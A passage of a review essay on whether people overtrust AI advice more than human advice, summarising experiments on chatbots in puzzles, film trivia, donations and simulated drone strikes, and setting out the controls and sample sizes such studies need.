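Participants also rated ChatGPT as more rational and more trustworthy, and said it had changed their minds slightly more. But the differences in donations between the groups were small enough to be chance. The study could still have missed a gap of several pounds. Participants' opinions of advisors were also a poor guide to behaviour in the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, where a preference for human advisors did not carry over to the use of advice.

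The transcripts suggest why. When advisors named a sum, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisors £35.90, so following either would have led to similar donations. ChatGPT also affirmed what people already planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisors. This is a fairer comparison of flattery than one with Reddit users, who often go to a forum to argue. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how it would divide the money, it said all 20 times that it would give the full £97 to charity.

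People have no reason to change a plan their advisor endorses, however much they trust the advisor. Average donations are also an imprecise measure of deference, because increases in some people's donations after a conversation could cancel out decreases in others'.

### Why the AI moved people in some studies and not in others

The most likely explanation is that only some of the advisors were trying to change anyone's mind. Jones et al., Greubel et al. and Hackenburg et al. all gave their AI a position to promote. Maier et al. asked theirs for advice and left the recommendation open. Their ChatGPT wrote eight times as much as the human advisors, so length alone is evidently not enough.

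In a further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI instructed to raise money for Save the Children talked to people who had a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. This weakens the objection that facts and arguments count for less when people decide how much of their own money to give away. But the two donation studies differ in more than the instruction to persuade. Giving up part of £1 is easier than giving up part of £97, and the people in this experiment did not know they were talking to an AI.

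Knowing the source can't fully explain the contrast, because investors in the fund experiment also knew they were talking to an AI and still followed its advice. Disclosure also didn't convince everyone. In the study by Maier and colleagues, only 64 percent of those with a human advisor thought they had talked to a person, even after being assured that there was no deception.

### What a message effect means in practice

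A message effect can have consequences as serious as those of a label effect. On the figures above, if a bank replaced its lay advisors with a chatbot that promoted the wrong fund, about 14 more customers in every 100 would choose that fund.

The best way to reduce a chatbot's influence depends on what causes it. Telling investors that the bank might profit from their choice did not noticeably reduce the chatbot's influence. In the debates about policy, limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies reduced its influence by about 4 points. A chatbot's instructions also matter, since the same chatbot helped investors avoid a mistake or led them into one depending on which fund it was told to promote.

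Shorter replies would also leave out useful information, which would make them a bad choice if people could tell good information from bad. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, they mostly could not. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people whose partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had made things up. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

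If a chatbot is persuasive because of what it writes, a financial advisor who pastes its reply into an email to a client may be about as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations with human persuaders, so their results describe people who write without AI help.

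## Studies of deference to AI that had no human advisor

Some of the most striking recent figures on deference to AI come from experiments that compare people advised by an AI with people who have no advisor, or compare one kind of AI with another. These experiments can show how much an AI changes people's answers, but not whether a human advisor giving the same advice would have changed them as much.

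### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants each answered seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

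In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone, and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each question. On about half of the questions, chosen at random, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a short explanation. On the rest, it gave the right answer. Participants could consult it as much as they liked, or not at all, before typing their own answer.

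| | Accurate chatbot | Faulty chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people opened the chat | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Follow rate among those who opened it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, whether or not people opened it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Participants without the chatbot got 45.8 percent right. Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people's readiness to do this was "pretty shocking".

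How shocking this result is depends on how people respond to other advisors' mistakes. Suppose another group had been able to message a maths tutor, and the tutor's mistakes had also cut accuracy to 31 percent. The figures in the table would be the same, but there would be no sign of overtrust specific to AI. If the tutor's mistakes had cut accuracy only to 40 percent, more than half of the loss would be specific to the AI.

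#### How much the faulty chatbot changed

The follow rate of 79.8 percent covers only cases where people chose to open the chat. People opened it on 52.8 percent of the faulty questions, so they adopted a wrong AI answer on about 42 percent of all faulty questions.

Even the 42 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong was only 14 percentage points lower than without AI. More than half of the answers were wrong without a chatbot, and the faulty chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people tend to give on these puzzles.

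The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors the faulty chatbot caused. People who left the chat closed seem to have been right about as often as the group without AI, so those who opened it would probably have been right about 46 percent of the time on their own. With a faulty chatbot, they were right at most 20 percent of the time. Out of every 100 consultations with a faulty chatbot, about 80 ended with the chatbot's answer, but roughly 54 would have ended in a mistake anyway. The chatbot therefore turned about 26 right answers into wrong ones, or slightly more. That is a serious effect, but only about a third as large as the 80 percent follow rate.

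Across their three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73 percent of consultations with a faulty chatbot as "surrender" because the person gave the chatbot's answer. They did not ask people for an answer before the consultation or record how they reached their final one. So someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

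The news article *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) goes a little further than the evidence by presenting trust as a cause. People who trusted AI more did follow the faulty chatbot more often, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected their trust. The link may also not be specific to AI, since people who trust tutors may follow a mistaken tutor more often too.

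#### Paying people and telling them when they are wrong

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy but did not detectably change how well they told good AI answers from bad ones.

The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. All participants had the chatbot on every question except one, placed at random, which measured how well they did without it.

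| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate on correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Follow rate on wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |
| Correct answers without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers, accurate chatbot | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers, faulty chatbot | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Incentives and feedback made people much better at rejecting wrong advice. But they also made people better at the puzzles, so there were more right answers that a faulty chatbot could change to wrong ones. Without incentives and feedback, people scored about 12 points lower with a faulty chatbot than on the question they answered alone. With incentives and feedback, they scored about 19 points lower. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, since each person answered only one question without AI.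 Still, there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, even though people followed it less often.

Shaw and Nave combined the payments and the feedback, so their experiment cannot show which mattered. Payment could have motivated people to check the chatbot's reasoning, and feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable. In the photograph experiments by Sah and colleagues, feedback made people more selective about human advice.

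### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the kind of pet a character has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Participants could leave an answer blank or write that they did not know.

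The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, because a language model is likely to make up an answer about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. The researchers intended these errors to rule out the possibility that people were sensibly relying on an accurate tool.

In the first experiment, participants without AI withheld 36 percent of their answers, while those who could ask the model withheld 6 percent. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment (Study 1b), participants who pressed a button saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. Participants without AI withheld 44 percent of their answers, and those with it withheld 3 percent.

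In the later experiments, across the groups with no money at stake, people answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 percent with it. One experiment also measured confidence. People without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, close to their accuracy of 27.6 percent. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 but were right 10 percent of the time.

#### Where the extra mistakes came from

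Answers in these experiments were withheld, correct or wrong, so the share of wrong answers can also be calculated from the published figures. For the last two experiments, the table shows the groups with no money at stake. In Study 3 participants had to ask for the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

| | Study 3: no AI | Study 3: AI on request | Study 4: no AI | Study 4: AI shown automatically |
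|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 31.7% | 1.7% | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| Correct | 27.8% | 10.5% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Wrong | 40.5% | 87.8% | 38.4% | 91.6% |

In Study 3, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of withheld answers fell by about 30 points, and the share of correct answers fell by 17. Most of the additional mistakes therefore came where people would otherwise have withheld an answer.

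The advice was also not quite as wrong as the researchers intended. One stored answer gave the football team white shirts with blue trim, and another made the turtle in the film *Momo* green. The paper's scoring key accepts "white" and "green", so at least two of the 18 stored answers could count as correct. Someone who copied all 18 would then score about 11 percent. People with AI scored about that low, which suggests that most of them copied nearly every answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how often people followed the advice.

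### Whether people resist human advice more

Marcoccia and colleagues did not include a human advisor in their study, but they compare their results with research on human advice. They point out that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, and argue that their participants did the opposite.

That comparison is weak because the one-third figure comes mostly from estimation tasks, where people can move part of the way toward the advice. The answers here were categories, such as "cat" or "capuchin monkey", so participants couldn't partly adopt the advice. They also didn't give an answer of their own before seeing it, which tends to increase deference.

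Many participants had no answer of their own to give up. People without AI left about a third of the questions blank, and their low confidence suggests that they guessed on many of the others. Some of their correct answers were probably guesses too, since "green" is a natural thing to say about a turtle and the scoring key accepts "a car" as the vehicle that one character drives. People don't need to trust an advisor much to give up a guess like that.

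People don't always discount human advice that heavily. In an experiment by Sah and colleagues, participants who received no feedback almost fully adopted the answers of very confident human advisors, though this was also an estimation task.

The loss of correct answers gives Marcoccia and colleagues a better argument. The AI group answered more questions than the other group but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people knew or could have worked out, not just filled in blanks. But a confident human advisor, such as a film critic who described the wrong uniform, might have replaced just as many.

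### Whether following the AI was reasonable

Given the AI's actual accuracy, participants in the film experiments clearly overtrusted it and would have done much better to ignore it. Whether people overtrusted the chatbot in the puzzle experiments depends on the group. The chatbot was right about half the time. In the first experiment, people with access to it averaged 51 percent correct across questions with accurate and faulty advice, compared with 46 percent for people without it, so the way they used it helped them slightly on balance. In the third experiment, people with incentives and feedback averaged 63 percent with the chatbot and 64 percent without it, so they gained nothing from the chatbot, which was less accurate than they were.

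Neither paper measured how accurate participants expected the AI to be on these questions. GPT-4o without hidden instructions would probably solve most short puzzles, so people who had used ChatGPT before had some reason to expect good answers. In the first experiment, participants also got no feedback that could have corrected them. With feedback, someone who opened the chat on half of the questions would have learned whether it was right on only about three of them, which is little evidence of its accuracy.

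The film questions were harder for an AI, but participants could not easily have known that. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Participants never learned which model they were using, and someone who expected it to perform like those three would have had good reason to use its answer. The researchers are right that people were not relying on a reliable tool, but this does not show that people had evidence that it was unreliable.

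#### When it makes sense to withhold an answer

In the experiments without incentives, a wrong answer carried no greater penalty than a blank one. Participants who wanted to get questions right could therefore enter any plausible answer without risk, whatever its source. Withheld answers could have fallen from 44 to 3 percent even if participants seriously doubted the advice.

Some groups in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer. Under this rule, a person should answer only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

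In Study 3, every question came with a reminder of the rule. People without AI withheld 41 percent of their answers, and people with AI withheld 8 percent. If the payment rule were applied to all six questions, people without AI would lose about 3 cents on average and people with it would lose about 36 cents. Money did make people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and with AI available they got 16 percent right instead of 10.5 percent.

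The large loss shows that the AI misled people, but they may still have decided reasonably given their beliefs. In the earlier experiment with the same payments, people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that means they thought their answers had roughly a 70 percent chance of being right, it was reasonable for them to answer. They were too confident, and whether that was unreasonable depends again on what they knew about the AI.

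### Asking for advice and being shown it

The 80 percent follow rate in the puzzle experiment may not be comparable to the 50 to 62 percent rate at which doctors followed wrong diagnoses in the chest X-ray experiment. In the puzzle experiment, people chose whether to consult a live assistant, while everyone in the X-ray experiment saw the advice. People who ask for help want an answer and may already have decided to use it, whereas some who are shown advice without asking may have preferred to work alone.

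The film experiments suggest that choosing whether to see the AI's answer made little difference. People withheld almost nothing, whether they had to press a button to see the answer or it appeared automatically. They got slightly fewer questions right when it appeared automatically, but the two versions were separate experiments with different participants. When people had the button and no money at stake, they pressed it on 88 percent of the questions, so showing the answer every time could hardly have changed much.

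Showing the chatbot's answer automatically could have made more of a difference in the puzzle experiments, because people opened the chat on only about half of the questions. Many people who chose to solve the puzzle themselves would then have seen the chatbot's answer too. They might have resisted it more, or they might have found it hard to ignore.

### Adding a human advisor

A fair comparison with human advisors on the puzzles should still let participants choose whether to ask for help. One group could have a button that opens a chat with an AI, and another group could have one that opens a chat with a maths tutor. Both advisors would be described as equally accurate, reply after the same delay and send the same explanations. The tutors could do this by sending prepared messages.

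The researchers would then need to report how often people followed wrong answers when they asked for advice, and how often they adopted wrong answers across all questions the advisor would get wrong, including those where they didn't ask. Suppose people ask the AI on 53 percent of questions and follow 80 percent of its wrong answers, while they ask the tutor on 30 percent and follow 90 percent. The tutor has the higher follow rate, but people adopt the AI's wrong answers on 42 percent of all such questions, compared with 27 percent for the tutor.

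The figure for all questions also makes the comparison between the tutor and the AI fairer. Random assignment makes the two whole groups similar, but the people who choose to ask a tutor may be more socially confident, or more desperate for help, than those who choose to ask an AI. Asking a person can be embarrassing, so people might ask the tutor less often even if they trusted the tutor just as much. Keeping the tutor anonymous would reduce this problem but not remove it.

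The film experiments would be easier to extend because most of them used stored answers. Researchers could show everyone the same sentence about Asenath's pet monkey and change only whether they attributed it to an AI, a film expert, another participant or nobody.

Showing the answers without a source would test the broadest explanation, that people stop saying "I don't know" whenever they see a plausible answer. If people in that group also withheld 3 percent of their answers, the effect would have little to do with AI. Attributing the answers to another participant would test whether an ordinary person's confident claim has the same effect. Attributing them to a film expert is the most important addition for a claim about overtrust in AI, since people might reasonably expect both an AI and an expert to know more about films than a stranger does.

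### A robot's advice on simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) compared several advisors, all of them robots. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

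The robot disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and said the final decision was the participant's.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a humanlike robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and whether it was in the room made no detectable difference. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent for their final answers after a disagreement.

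The second experiment tested 423 people online with three projected robots. Participants reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when a talking humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. A machine that talked but did not look human had about as much influence as the humanlike one. The robot's human features therefore mattered little in this task. The experiment did not test how people would respond to a human, because even the most humanlike robot was openly a robot.

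Participants who changed their answers clearly overtrusted the robot, given its actual accuracy. It disagreed at random, so a disagreement was no evidence that a participant's first answer was wrong, and the best policy was never to switch. But participants received no feedback and rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves (3.78 versus 2.85 on a five-point scale), so deferring to it made sense given what they believed.

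Participants' only clue to the AI's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. If two parties independently answer questions with two options, they will disagree half the time in the long run only if at least one of them is guessing. Participants could have noticed this over the 12 rounds. But they would still have had to work out who was guessing, and people with so little faith in their own memory may well have concluded that they were.

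The missing comparison is with a human advisor, described as a trained image analyst, who disagrees at random in the same words as the AI. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) included a human advisor in a different military task. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a command simulation with either a human or a robot assistant. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, and could revise their choice after their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths.

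Ten of the 21 cadets with a human advisor changed their answer, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot. Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and one called the human advisor "an idiot". The nearly equal rates give no sign that cadets deferred more to the robot, but with so few cadets the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so it can't show whether people would follow a human who misidentified a target as readily as they followed the robot that did.

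## The controls a study needs before it can claim overtrust in AI

An experiment in which people follow an AI's mistakes can lead researchers to make one of three claims. The weakest is that people follow wrong AI advice. A stronger claim is that people overtrust AI, meaning they follow it more than its accuracy warrants. The strongest is that people overtrust an AI more than they would a matched human advisor, which is called AI-specific overtrust here.

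It is easy to confuse deferring to an AI with overestimating its accuracy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, treats the "cognitive surrender" in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments as an especially consequential result of people overestimating AI. The experiments showed that participants often repeated a faulty chatbot's answers, but not how accurate they had expected it to be.

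Each control in the table rules out one explanation of the results other than overtrust. A study that makes a stronger claim also needs the controls listed for the weaker ones.

| To show that people… | Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| follow wrong AI advice | A no-advice group | They would have made the same mistakes alone |
| | Incentives for accuracy | They did not care whether they were right |
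| follow AI more than it deserves | Both right and wrong advice | Following the AI pays off overall |
| | Stated or measured beliefs about accuracy | They had good reason to expect better advice |
| | A benchmark set in advance | The researchers picked a standard that made deference look excessive |
| overtrust AI more than a matched human | A human advisor with the same stated accuracy and expertise | They would follow anyone with that record |
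| | Identical messages | The AI gave better or more persuasive advice |
| | Equal confidence and delivery | The AI seemed surer or replied faster |
| | A check that people believed the label | They were responding to some other source |
| | Several tasks | They think AI is good at this task in particular |

### Following wrong advice

A no-advice group shows how many mistakes people would have made without advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports overreliance among people with one kind of AI assistance, who adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. But the questions were hard. People who rejected a wrong suggestion still answered correctly only 28.9 percent of the time, so many of those who adopted one would probably have been wrong without it.

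Instead of using a no-advice group, researchers can record each person's answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this method can't measure reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Answering first may also reduce deference, so researchers could ask only a random half of participants to answer first and measure the difference.

Studies need incentives because people with nothing at stake may copy an answer just to finish sooner. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people asked the AI for help less often when mistakes cost them money. Their experiments also show that adding a measurement can change behaviour. In the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, people with no AI and no money at stake withheld 17 percent of their answers, compared with 32 to 44 percent in the other four experiments. The researchers suggest that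 the ratings may have encouraged guessing.

### Following AI more than it deserves

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a person's reliance on AI with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right on each question. The person's shortfall from this benchmark is split into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions.

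For example, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI has a 90 percent chance of being right on 70 of them and a 20 percent chance on the other 30. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 70 and ignores it on the 30, getting 63 + 24 = 87 right on average. Someone who had to follow the AI 90 times could get at most 75 right on average, by following it on all of the 70 and on 20 of the 30. The table compares the ideal with two people who choose at random when to follow the AI.

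| | Times they follow the AI | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 70 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who follows too often | 90 | 65 | 12 | 10 |
| Person who follows the ideal number of times | 70 | 58 | 0 | 29 |

The person who follows the AI 90 times relies on it too much by this measure, but gets more questions right than the person who follows it 70 times. The AI is right in 69 of the 100 disagreements, so anyone who can't tell the two kinds of question apart should follow it every time, despite the reliance loss.

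#### How expectations drive reliance

People can only act on the accuracy they expect from an advisor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) varied both an AI's accuracy and whether people knew how accurate it was. Their 545 participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, saw an AI's guess for each, and chose which guess to submit. They earned $3 if their final guess for one randomly selected transcript was right.

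The AI's guesses came from the language model GPT-4. The researchers selected transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned how accurate it was before choosing.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI, accuracy hidden | Switched to the AI, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
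|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

When participants didn't know the AI's accuracy, they used the worst version almost as often as the best. On average, they expected about three of its five guesses to be right, whichever version they had, and those who expected more correct guesses switched to the AI's answers more often. Telling participants the AI's accuracy made them switch less often to the answers of the two weaker versions, but made no detectable difference for the version that was as accurate as people expected.

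Whether participants overtrusted the weakest version depends on the benchmark. It was right on only 20 percent of the transcripts they saw, worse than guessing at random among three contestants, so by that standard they followed it too much. But GPT-4 had been right on 56 percent of all 132 transcripts in the researchers' collection, close to the 60 percent participants expected. Their expectation was wrong only for the transcripts the researchers had selected. Researchers who choose a benchmark after seeing results like these can report either serious overtrust or good judgment. Bhattacharya and colleagues observe that computing research often discusses over-reliance without comparing it to an optimal level.

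The disclosed condition is better evidence of overtrust. Participants who knew that the AI was right on only one transcript in five still switched to its answer on 14 percent of transcripts. If errors are independent, even someone guessing at random is twice as likely to be right as this AI when the two disagree. However, these participants' accuracy did not fall, so they may have switched mostly when they had good reason to doubt their own guess. The study also did not include an equally poor human advisor, whom people might have followed just as often.

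The results also show why a comparison between an AI and a human has to account for expected accuracy. Participants switched 6 points more often when the disclosed accuracy was 60 percent than when it was 40 percent. If people expect an AI to be 20 points more accurate than a human, they might switch to its answer about 6 points more often without any bias towards AI. This estimate is rough because the two versions of the AI came with different transcripts.

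The timing of a question about the AI's expected accuracy can affect a study's results. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked it at the end, when participants could have adjusted their answers to justify their choices. They therefore ran extra groups of 30 who answered before seeing the AI's guesses and could earn $1.50 for a correct answer. These groups also expected about 60 percent accuracy, but answering early changed how often people switched to the weakest AI. One solution is to measure expectations in a separate sample that never has to decide whether to follow the advice.

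### Overtrusting AI more than a person

Researchers can make almost any result likely through their choice of human advisor. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites earlier research suggesting that how experimenters describe the human and the algorithm affects how competent each seems. This could explain why some studies find algorithm aversion and others find algorithm appreciation. Stating the same accuracy for both advisors does not fully solve the problem, so a study should also measure what people expect from each.

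Many studies of reliance on AI don't address whether people defer to AI more than to other confident advisors. Raees and Papangelis compared 22 experiments by their measures, procedures, subject areas, participants' expertise and whether the AI was real or simulated. Their review's main categories did not include whether an experiment had a human advisor.

Using identical messages under both labels isolates the label's effect, but the size of that effect can depend on whether the messages are written in the style of an AI or an expert. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher with an expert label than with no label. Labels made comparatively little difference to ratings of expert-style advice.

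*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also varied the style and label of financial advice independently, with 285 participants. Expert style and an expert label each increased people's stated intention to rely on the advice, and there was no sign that the effect of style depended on the label. Both papers measured opinions or intentions, not whether people followed the advice.

Participants also have to believe the label that identifies their advisor as human or AI. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with only the participants who believed their human advisor was human, and the donation results were the same. Excluding doubters can bias a comparison, so it is better to design the study so that nearly everyone believes the label, and to report the results for all participants as well.

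A study also needs several tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues could have concluded that people favour AI advice if they had tested only art, or that people favour human advice if they had tested only sarcasm.

### When following more wrong advice helps

Even if people follow an AI's wrong advice more often than that of a perfectly matched human advisor, this does not prove that they overtrust AI in particular. An experiment might ask two-option questions and show everyone the same advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. A participant counts as following the advice if their final answer matches it.

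| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate on right advice | 85% | 75% |
| Follow rate on wrong advice | 60% | 50% |
| Discrimination | 25 points | 25 points |

The AI label raises the follow rate on wrong advice from 50 to 60 percent, which could easily produce a headline about blind faith in machines. But it raises the follow rate on right advice by just as much. Its effect on people's accuracy therefore depends on how often the advice is right:

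accuracy = (share of advice that is right × follow rate on right advice) + (share that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

When advice labeled as AI is right 80 percent of the time, participants' accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 76 percent. The next table gives the results for other levels of advice accuracy, assuming the follow rates stay the same.

| Advice is right | Accuracy with AI label | Accuracy with human label | Accuracy if people followed all advice |
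|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 53.5% | 57.5% | 30% |

The AI label raises accuracy when the advice is right 80 percent of the time, makes no difference when it is right half the time, and lowers accuracy when it is right only 30 percent of the time. In the 80 percent case, both groups would do even better if they always followed the advice, so neither is too deferential overall.

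The break-even point is 50 percent here because the label raises both follow rates equally. If it had raised the follow rate by 5 points for right advice and 10 points for wrong advice, it would help only if more than two thirds of the advice was right. In the original example, the break-even point would rise to 75 percent if following a wrong recommendation did three times as much harm as following a right one did good.

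If researchers make half of the advice wrong to study errors, they might report that the AI label increases errors on wrong advice without improving overall accuracy. If the real system is right 95 percent of the time and people follow its advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the same label would raise accuracy by 9 points. An experiment should report follow rates for right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can work out the label's effect for a more or less accurate system.

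### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

Many of the comparisons between AI and human advisors found no statistically significant difference. This can mean that the two are about equally influential, or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

Suppose people follow a human's wrong advice 50 percent of the time and an AI's 60 percent of the time. A study with 100 people per group and one decision per person would have only about a 30 percent chance of finding a significant difference. It would need about 390 people per group to raise that chance to 80 percent. Both figures assume the usual two-sided test with a 5 percent threshold.

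Researchers need a different test to show that two rates are nearly equal. Before collecting data, they choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as 5 percentage points. They then calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each limit.

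If each person makes one decision and both groups have the same true rate of about 50 percent, a study needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80 percent chance of passing. If the true rates differ by 2 points, which is still within the limit, it needs about 3,400 per group.

Asking each person for several decisions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than the number of decisions suggests, because some people follow nearly all advice and others almost none. If each person makes ten decisions and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, the study needs about 110 people per group to detect the 10-point difference and 480 to show equivalence within 5 points. With one decision per person and rates near 50 percent, detecting a 10-point difference in discrimination between two advisors takes about four times as many people in total as detecting the same difference in follow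 rates, because it means comparing two differences.

Researchers sometimes treat a non-significant difference as proof of equality. Bhattacharya and colleagues call the switch rates of 22, 24 and 25 percent in their hidden-accuracy groups "statistically equivalent". Even if every decision is treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 3-point difference between the worst and best AI runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 points. That range includes 8 points, the size of the effect of disclosing the worst AI's accuracy, which the researchers consider important.

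Maier and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The donations were about five times as likely under the hypothesis that AI and human advisors had the same effect as under the researchers' alternative, which allowed for a wide range of differences. This is moderate evidence against a large difference, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. People advised by the AI gave £2.50 less on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test result, of about £7 less to £2 more. If the researchers had decided in advance to treat differences under £5 as equivalent, the study would not have shown equivalence, because the interval extends beyond £5 less.

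### How the main studies compare

The table scores nine studies on the controls that differ most between them. For Logg and colleagues, it covers the first photograph experiment; for Gaube and colleagues, the 2021 X-ray experiment; for Glickman and Sharot, the main test with faces; and for Jones and colleagues, the experiment with human advisors. "Unaided answers" means the study had a no-advice group or recorded participants' answers before they saw the advice.

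| Study | Unaided answers | Right and wrong advice | Accuracy stated | Human advisor | Same messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Peers | Yes |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Equally accurate person | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Experienced radiologist | Yes |
| Cecil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | New colleague | Yes |
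| Glickman and Sharot | Yes | Yes | No | Peer | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, but participants saw the correct answers | Peers | No |
| Shaw and Nave | Yes | Yes | No | None | – |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Yes | Almost all wrong | No | None | – |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Yes | Yes | For half of participants | None | – |

The studies by Vodrahalli and colleagues and by Gaube and colleagues come closest to a fair test of AI-specific overtrust. A much larger study that included an expert advisor, as Gaube and colleagues did, and recorded participants' answers before they saw the advice, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, would clearly improve on both.

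### The cost of fixing the message

Using identical messages makes the comparison between labels cleaner but can miss much of an AI's influence. Jones and colleagues found that one-line hints changed less than half as many answers as conversations did.

A fixed message may also misrepresent what the AI would tell people in a conversation. If Maier and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for advice once and shown every participant the answer, it would probably have been to give the full £97 to charity, far more than ChatGPT typically suggested in conversation. They argue that a model's advice depends on the user as well as the model, so researchers should study it in conversation.

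One compromise is to have everyone talk to the same AI under different labels. Boissin and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues did this in debates about conspiracy theories. The conversation stays natural, but people told they are talking to a human may not believe it.

The label could also change what people ask. In the donation experiment, people asked ChatGPT more factual and ethical questions than they asked human advisors, and more often requested advice outright. They knew which kind of advisor they had, so the label may have prompted some of this, although the advisors' replies differed too. If people ask more questions of an advisor labeled as AI, they will get more information from it, and the label's effect will include the effect of that extra information. Researchers can report this as the label's total effect, but they can't treat it as a measure of how people respond to identical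 advice.

Using live human advisors also requires two people to be available at the same time. Jones and colleagues moved participants who had waited three minutes without finding a human partner into the AI group, where they made up 47 percent of the people receiving advice. People who join when few others are online may differ from the rest, so this weakens the random assignment. The AI's advantage remained when the researchers excluded these participants. A simpler safeguard would be to pair people first, then randomly assign each pair to talk to each other or to the AI.
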